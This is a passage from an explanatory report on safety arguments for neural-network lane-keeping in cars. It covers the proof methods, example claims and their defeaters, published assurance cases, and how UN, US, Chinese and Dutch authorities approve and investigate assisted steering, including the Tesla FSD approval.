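Two of the agreements are less convincing than they look. On the urban road, the controllers trained in clear conditions left the lane on every lap in full fog and full low sun, although the calculated steering errors at full strength were only 69% and 37% of the limit. The method rejected these controllers because of intermediate blends, which none of the laps used, so the drives confirm the verdict but not the reason for it. The calculated errors at full strength may be low because of the averaging, which lets an error to the left in one bend cancel an error to the right in another. In another case, the car used up all of its spare distance,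 but both the drive and the calculation counted as passes.

This kind of proof can support a narrow claim about how much fog or darkness changes the average steering, but not yet the claim that the car stays in its lane. It also finds conditions where the system is weak in a few minutes, and engineers can then test those conditions by driving.

### The argument for the example car

The overall claim is that the system is acceptably safe on permitted motorways with a supervising driver. "Acceptably safe" here means at most one uncorrected lane departure per million kilometres. The table shows one way to divide the claim.

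| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard list is complete enough | Two separate hazard analyses, reports from the road | A hazard nobody thought of | Engineers |
| The data meets its requirements | Counts of recoveries, label checks, records of origin | A mistake all labellers make | Network |
| Gain and constant error stay within their limits | Real images from known offsets, recovery tests | Weak correction on worn markings | Network |
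| The steering fails at most once per 100,000 km | Closed-loop tests, supervised driving | Failures at exits that the test routes missed | Network |
| No command exceeds the steering caps | Tests of the limiting code | A wrong speed measurement | Limits |
| The system steers only in permitted conditions | Tests of the map, speed and rain checks | Roadworks newer than the map | Limits |
| Drivers correct at least 90% of failures in time | Takeovers compared with lane departures | Drivers watch less as the steering improves | Driver |
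| Fleet data shows when a claim stops being true | Indicators with alarm thresholds | Drivers correct a drift before the software records it | Manufacturer |

Engineers can deal with a defeater in three ways. They can refute it with new evidence, such as gain measurements on roads with worn markings. They can narrow the claim by keeping the system off such roads. Or they can accept the remaining risk and write down why.

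The steering caps have the clearest evidence in the table, but the safety argument for cases where the car steers too little depends on the network and the driver.

Relying on the driver to correct failures may not reduce road testing much. At 95% confidence, demonstrating a failure rate of one per 100,000 km takes 300,000 km without a failure, instead of the 3 million km calculated earlier. But the manufacturer also has to show that drivers correct 90% of the failures. That takes at least 29 failures, all corrected in time, and at one failure per 100,000 km, collecting that many would take about 2.9 million km. Staged failures on a test track are quicker, but people who know they are in a test may watch the road more closely.

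### Published cases

The published case closest to the control of a car's movement comes from Porsche and the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*, by Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues, describes a learned component that uses tyre noise, picked up by microphones in the wheel arches, to classify the road as dry or not. Other systems use the result to adjust the chassis and the power to the wheels.

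In an earlier version, limits elsewhere in the car kept the consequences of a wrong answer small, so ordinary quality management was enough for the component. Porsche then considered relaxing those limits to get more benefit from it. This led to a stricter ASIL B requirement that the component must not report a dry road when the road isn't dry. Steering caps involve the same tradeoff, since a tighter cap lowers the requirements on the network but makes the system less useful.

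The component has two advantages over a lane keeping network. First, it can report "not dry" whenever the microphones disagree or the sound is unfamiliar, and the worst result is overly cautious driving. A lane keeping network has no equivalent fallback, because no steering command is safe in every situation.

The component's other advantage is that its method is simple. It compares each sound with a stored pattern for a dry road. Engineers can inspect that pattern, and a small change in the sound cannot cause a large change in the result. Burton and colleagues could therefore argue that many combinations of tyre and road needed no separate test. But they could not settle what level of statistical performance they should demonstrate, and they recommend an outside review of the argument.

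The Bosch case is about how much a good test result proves in pedestrian recognition. When researchers hid the lower half of the pedestrians in 383 images, selected units inside the network responded to only 5% to 25% of the pedestrians, down from 80% to 85% in the unaltered images. The test score alone would not have shown that these units depended on people's legs. The experiment does not show how many pedestrians the network would miss. The same technique could show whether a steering network responds to the lane lines or to the crash barrier.

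Borg and colleagues published the most complete example, with all 34 of the documents and other items that AMLAS calls for. Their system, SMIRK, brakes for pedestrians in a simulator under deliberately simple conditions, but the safety case is still large. They learned that simulated data is particularly weak in examples of things other than pedestrians. Lane keeping has the same difficulty with things other than lane lines, such as tar seams, shadows and the remains of old paint.

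Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, wrote a safety case for SimLingo, a learned driving model that accepts spoken-style instructions in the CARLA simulator. Its main goals are to show that the model rejects dangerous instructions and follows safe ones. They included the second goal partly to avoid penalty points on the simulator's benchmark, which is not a safety argument.

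*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* covers a network that estimates battery charge. It leaves out ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors, but a camera-based system cannot omit the standard for that reason.

None of these cases covers continuous steering on public roads. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* finds that the public evidence for end-to-end driving in general consists mostly of benchmark results, with few formal guarantees.

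### Bias, confidence and retraining

People who write a safety case usually want the product to be released, so they may look for supporting evidence and stop when they have enough. Chen and colleagues note that engineers sometimes draw up the argument to document decisions they have already made. The method behind the SimLingo case is prone to this bias because its last step is to search the system's documents for something to support each of the lowest-level claims.

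Chen and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, a method that requires people writing a safety case to look for defeaters, or reasons the argument could be wrong, and include them in it. This helps, but people still list only the defeaters they can think of, and the researchers count handling defeaters and bias in practice among the method's unsolved problems. A separate team with its own data is a stronger safeguard.

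A manufacturer could also test the safety case itself by giving reviewers a controller with a flaw they haven't been told about, such as steering by image distortion, and seeing whether the argument leads them to reject it. Mutation testing is a similar check on comma.ai's safety code, in which faults are deliberately added to the code to see whether the tests catch them.

Another objection is that a safety case does not measure confidence. If the reviewers are 95% sure of each of the eight sub-claims in the table, and their doubts are independent, they should be only about 66% sure that all eight are true. A long argument can therefore be doubtful even when every step seems almost certain. But the 95% would be a guess for most of the sub-claims, and the doubts are not independent, because bad data would undermine several claims at once.

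Schnitzer and colleagues, who studied a driverless regional train, turn each concern into a pass-or-fail requirement. Where nothing can be measured, the requirement may be that a set number of independent experts have approved a decision. This makes the case easier to check, but the passes cannot be combined into a probability. It seems best to use numbers for claims that engineers can measure, such as the failure rate and the gain, and to state the remaining doubts in words.

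The most serious objection to a safety case for a learned controller is that retraining makes the evidence out of date. Wagner and Carlan propose a live safety case, in which software links each claim to its current evidence and flags the claims that a change affects. Retraining the example car's network would reopen the claims about gain and failure rate, and the claim about data if the recordings had changed. It would also cast doubt on the claim about drivers, who may supervise differently when the steering feels different. The tests of the steering caps would still be valid if the code for the caps had not changed.

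Each claim in a live case also has safety performance indicators, measurements that show when the claim may be false. Some count harm or near misses directly, which takes a lot of driving, while others give earlier warning. The car's average offset on straight roads is a good candidate for an early indicator in lane keeping, because it roughly equals the constant error divided by the gain. If an update moved the fleet's average from 5 cm to 15 cm, the manufacturer could notice within days, long before lane departures became frequent enough to count.

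Wagner and Carlan accept that a violation may mean taking the whole fleet out of service until engineers find the cause. They also warn against setting low safety targets at release in the hope that later updates will fix the problems. The manufacturer therefore still has to measure the gain and repeat the recovery tests before each release.

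## What approval authorities require

In Europe, a manufacturer has to convince an authority that a lane centring system is safe before selling it. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies its own cars, and the authority steps in later if it finds a defect. China requires approval before sale and has tightened its rules for assisted driving since 2025. Under both European and American rules, the manufacturer decides which recordings a learned controller trains on.

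### Regulation 79: a marked bend and a force gauge

The EU, Britain, Japan and many other countries apply vehicle regulations agreed at the United Nations. An authority tests a sample vehicle and reviews its documents. If the authority approves the vehicle, the approval covers every car of that type.

UN Regulation 79 covers steering equipment, including lane keeping with the driver's hands on the wheel. In the main lane keeping test, the car drives at constant speed round a marked bend that needs 80% to 90% of the highest sideways acceleration the manufacturer has declared. It passes if it crosses no lane marking and stays within a jerk limit. Other tests check that the car keeps to its declared acceleration, that the driver can override the steering with a force of at most 50 newtons, and that the car warns a driver who lets go of the wheel.

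If the manufacturer declares 3 m/s², the example car at 30 m/s has to follow a bend with a radius of 330 to 375 m. This test would expose a network that cannot follow curves, but it could easily miss one that does not correct its position. With the constant steering error of 0.0001 per metre used earlier, an uncorrected car drifts only about 50 cm in 100 m of road, so it would pass on a short bend. Testers also use dry asphalt and good markings, whereas a learned controller may make its weakest corrections where the markings are worn.

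The manufacturer has to document what the system does, how it stays safe when a part fails and what analysis supports this. Testers then simulate faults to check that the system behaves as documented. For software, the documents must outline the architecture and identify the design methods and tools. These requirements deal with faults such as a broken sensor much better than with a neural network that steers badly when every part is working.

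Regulation 79 allows the driver's hands to be off the wheel for up to 15 seconds before the system must give a visual warning, and up to 30 seconds before it must give an audible one. The system must switch off within another 30 seconds. The example car with the constant error leaves its lane after 4.3 seconds, so these warnings discourage long inattention but come too late for the driver to correct such a drift.

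### Regulation 171: audits, road tests and reports

UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed together while the driver supervises. Authorities audit the manufacturer's safety management and safety argument, then test the car on a track and on public roads. The manufacturer must declare the conditions in which the system works and explain what happens at their limits. A manufacturer that uses simulation as evidence must also show that the simulator is credible. Simulator credibility matters for learned steering, as NVIDIA's trouble with image distortion shows.

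The system must monitor whether the driver is attentive and escalate its warnings if the driver is not. After selling the system, the manufacturer must report safety-critical incidents and submit performance reports at least once a year, according to Electrek's (2026) coverage of Tesla's approval.

A separate EU rule covers distraction in all new cars, whether or not they steer themselves. Popa (2026), in *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars*, describes the required system as a camera that watches the driver's face for the whole journey. Above 50 km/h, the car must warn a driver who has looked away from the road for 3.5 seconds. The example car crosses the line after 1.6 seconds with a heading error of 1 degree.

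### Training data and software updates

Neither UN regulation specifies what a training set must contain, how accurate its labels must be or how many recoveries it must include. An auditor can ask about these things, but the manufacturer has no fixed standard to meet. The EU's AI Act requires relevant and representative training data for high-risk AI systems, but this requirement does not apply directly to cars that need type approval. The European Commission only has to take it into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

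UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have a certified process for managing software updates. The certificate lasts up to three years. Before each update, the manufacturer assesses whether the change affects anything the approval covers. If it does, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority before installing the update.

The manufacturer is therefore the first to judge a retrained network. Retraining can change how a car steers without changing any declared speed, acceleration or warning time. A manufacturer that looks only at the declared values might conclude nothing relevant has changed, even if the gain on worn markings has halved.

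### Self-certification and recall

US manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, none of which covers lane centring. NHTSA, the road safety agency, can investigate once the cars are in use. A manufacturer must recall cars with a safety defect even if the repair is a software update that owners receive at home.

NHTSA's powers also apply to small companies. In 2016 it sent comma.ai detailed questions about the safety of its first driver assistance product, and the founder cancelled the product within days. A month later the company published openpilot as open-source software.

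A completed investigation of Tesla's Autopilot shows what this approach can find. It ran from 2021 to April 2024 and covered Autosteer, Autopilot's lane centring function. According to NHTSA's closing report, investigators reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, many of them for lack of data. They sorted the other 467 as follows:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
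| The car left the road on a slippery surface | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 |

More than half of these crashes were road departures. The last group involved the muddled handover from the hazard list at the start, in which a driver turned the wheel enough to switch off the automatic steering and did not realise that the car had stopped following the lane.

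Investigators also found 59 crashes in which the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. They linked foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes and concluded that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system" did not suit a system that drivers could use so freely.

Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but recalled about two million cars in December 2023. An update made the warnings more prominent and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. NHTSA then opened a second inquiry into whether the update was enough, because crashes had continued and drivers could reverse part of the remedy.

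The investigation produced strong evidence about drivers, but it took nearly three years. It could not establish how often the steering failed, because crash reports leave out failures that drivers corrected. US rules had not required a failure rate before sale.

The same concern returned in 2026, when the US National Transportation Safety Board linked drivers' overreliance on assisted driving to two fatal crashes. The system was Ford's BlueCruise, which already had European approval, according to *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation based in Brussels. Approval before sale therefore does not guarantee that drivers will keep watching the road.

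### China after the Xiaomi crash

In March 2025 three people died in a Xiaomi car that had been using assisted driving on a motorway. Roadworks had closed the carriageway ahead and diverted the traffic. According to Xiaomi, the system warned the driver, who took over, but the car hit a concrete barrier a few seconds after the warning. China's industry ministry then told manufacturers not to advertise such systems as self-driving.

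A month before the crash, the ministry and the market regulator told manufacturers to test updates thoroughly and file them with the authorities. In September 2025 the ministry published a draft mandatory standard for systems that combine steering and speed control, and planned to apply it from 2027. The draft requires track tests, road tests and a review of safety documents, and cars must monitor both the driver's hands and gaze. The draft resembles Regulation 171 more than the American approach.

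### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

Besides keeping a lane, Tesla's supervised driving system turns at junctions, overtakes and drives in cities. It is still the most informative case for learned steering in Europe, because the authorities had to apply rules written for separate functions to one network that does many tasks.

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's system, then called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), on 10 April 2026. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) puts the number of compliance requirements at more than 400. The system did not fit all existing rules, so RDW used Article 39 of the EU's type approval regulation, which lets a member state make an exception for technology that has no harmonised rules yet (heise, *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*). Other states can recognise the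 approval or wait for an EU decision.

Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency, lists the features that did not fit existing rules and needed exemptions. The driver may take both hands off the wheel, which existing rules allow only on motorways. The car can adapt its speed to other traffic when it cannot reliably determine the speed limit. Further exemptions cover an "end-to-end system that operates as a single entity". For these exemptions, the applicant must show that the system is at least as safe as the current requirements demand.

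### Eighteen months of evidence

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of assessment. The authority's own staff carried out over 1,000 test runs, and testing on tracks and public roads took more than 3,000 hours. RDW also compared data from 1.8 million km driven in Europe with the system to data from recent Teslas without it. RDW's data experts checked how Tesla had collected the data and reviewed the company's statistical analysis.

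This is far more than a bend test under Regulation 79, but all of it concerns how the finished system drove. RDW does not describe any check of the recordings or labels that Tesla used for training.

The trials also covered too little distance to reveal much about rare failures. Even 1.8 million km with no lane departures would show, at 95% confidence, only that the mean distance between departures is at least 600,000 km, and the example safety case required a million. The comparison with other Teslas also depends on who was driving. Tesla's own drivers carried out the trials in Finland, and if the same was true elsewhere, they may have caught more mistakes than customers will.

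RDW's conclusion has become more cautious. In April it wrote that strict monitoring of the driver made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". By June it described the system as "at least as safe", which is all that Article 39 requires.

By mid-June nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million km since the approval, "without any relevant incidents". The transport minister, Vincent Karremans, gave parliament the same figures after an MP raised 67 deaths in US crashes involving Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, according to a transcript published by the platform 1848.

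How reassuring this is depends on what counts as relevant. Dutch roads have very roughly one death per 200 million vehicle-kilometres, so 24 million km would normally include about 0.1 deaths. A system somewhat better or somewhat worse than ordinary driving would probably have none. A system that just met the example safety case's targets would have failed 240 times in that distance and left its lane 24 times. Most of those departures would have ended without a collision, so a count of serious incidents would not include them.

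### Objections and replies

Within a week of the approval, ETSC sent RDW nine questions (*Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised*, 2026). ETSC asked for evidence that the system improves safety beyond the automatic braking and lane departure prevention that EU law already requires. It also asked how RDW assessed overreliance after weeks or months of use, and how the car deals with a driver who is holding a phone.

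RDW had to judge whether the system was as safe as existing ones, while ETSC wants proof that it makes roads safer and adds no new risks, which is more than the law requires. But RDW had itself described correct use of the system as "a positive contribution to road safety", so it was fair to ask for the evidence. RDW replies that its assessment did not rely only on the manufacturer's information, and that commercial confidentiality limits what it can publish.

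ETSC also pointed to two NHTSA investigations of the American version, one into traffic violations such as running red lights and the other into whether the system warns drivers when glare or other conditions degrade its cameras. RDW says the European and American versions are not comparable. If so, the American mileage cannot support the European approval either. Tesla's announcement of the approval referred to "billions of kilometers", which heise takes to be worldwide data.

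The dispute over Tesla's figures grew in June. ETSC cites a Reuters report that Tesla gave European regulators misleading safety data. Sterling's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval* reports that Karremans denies RDW based its approval on Tesla's statistics.

Lambert (2026), in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, summarises emails between Tesla and the Dutch regulator, RDW, that Reuters obtained. Tesla disputed a €365,000 bill for five months of RDW's work, and a week later an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how RDW might reduce that work. Tesla argued that its own test reports should be enough without an inspector present, and RDW offered to watch some tests remotely. When Tesla resisted a meeting about software updates, an RDW employee replied that the authority did not want to "dive too deep in technical details".

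The emails do not show that the system is unsafe, and the 3,000 hours of testing still count as evidence. The exchange about updates is the most troubling, because the next version may steer differently from the one RDW tested. RDW has since made one useful change, requiring Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly.

Traficom raised more practical concerns. It describes the driver as the system's primary means of managing risk, but a driver with both hands off the wheel has to grip it, possibly while it is turning, before correcting anything. When sideways acceleration is at the ISO limit, the example car's driver has half a second to start steering back. Traficom also noted that Tesla's maintenance programme includes no regular condition inspections, which matter because worn parts can delay the steering.

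### The vote on 15 December

Several states objected most strongly to a setting that let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. Tesla had argued that a car driving strictly at the limit could disrupt faster traffic. Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that RDW approved changes in November that cut the margin to 10%. Jakobi adds in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the setting now returns to zero each time the car starts, that attention warnings come earlier, and that the driver must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving.

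Approval requires votes from at least 15 of the 27 EU member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. The states vote in the Technical Committee for Motor Vehicles, which held two meetings without a vote and then moved its December meeting from the 1st to the 15th (Reuters, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*, 2026).

Germany's transport minister came out in favour of EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software in October, according to Stan's *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (2026). On 4 December France, which had been one of the most vocal critics, announced that it would vote for it. France also asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely on French roads, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Tesla began installing the software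 in some cars in China the same day.

Jakobi counts twelve states that recognise the Dutch approval, including Italy. If all of them vote yes along with France and Germany, there would be 14 yes votes, or 15 if the twelve do not include the Netherlands. Recognition does not commit a state to a yes vote, so the result is still open. The Commission was preparing a draft decision in early December and had written that everyone involved still considered technical changes necessary. If the draft fails, the national approvals lapse after six months.

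A yes vote would also affect other manufacturers, because the Commission would then have to propose changes to Regulation 171, according to ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*. Traficom expects the changes to take about two years, after which any manufacturer could use them. ETSC also says that the committee meets in private and that outside groups have no formal say.

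### Which parts of the safety argument the rules enforce

The table compares European rules with the claims in the example safety case. No US rule enforces any of these claims for lane centring before a vehicle is sold.

| Claim | What European authorities check | What they leave to the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard list is complete enough | The manufacturer's analysis, in an audit | Finding hazards that nobody listed |
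| The data meets its requirements | No fixed standard | Which drives to record, how to label them, how many recoveries to include |
| Gain and constant error stay within limits | Lane keeping on well-marked test roads, some public roads | The response to each offset, especially on worn markings |
| The steering rarely fails | Test drives; in Tesla's case, a comparison with similar cars | Setting a maximum failure rate and showing that the system meets it |
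| No command exceeds the caps | Track tests of acceleration and override force | Testing the limiting code itself |
| The system steers only in permitted conditions | Declared limits and how the system responds to them | How reliably the car detects each limit |
| Drivers correct most failures | Attention monitoring and warnings | The share of failures that drivers correct |
| Fleet data shows when a claim stops being true | Incident reports and periodic performance reports | Counting drifts that drivers corrected |

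The rules are strictest about the steering caps and the warnings, which testers can measure in an afternoon, and weakest about the training data and the gain, where behaviour cloning's characteristic failure arises.

An authority with access to the network's output could check the gain by running the three-camera test described earlier after every update, without inspecting any training data. Measuring failure rates takes far more driving, but at their average pace up to June, the Dutch cars would cover the 3 million km from the earlier calculation in little more than a week. RDW already receives monthly reports, so it would mainly need to require that they count lane departures and steering takeovers, separately for each software version.
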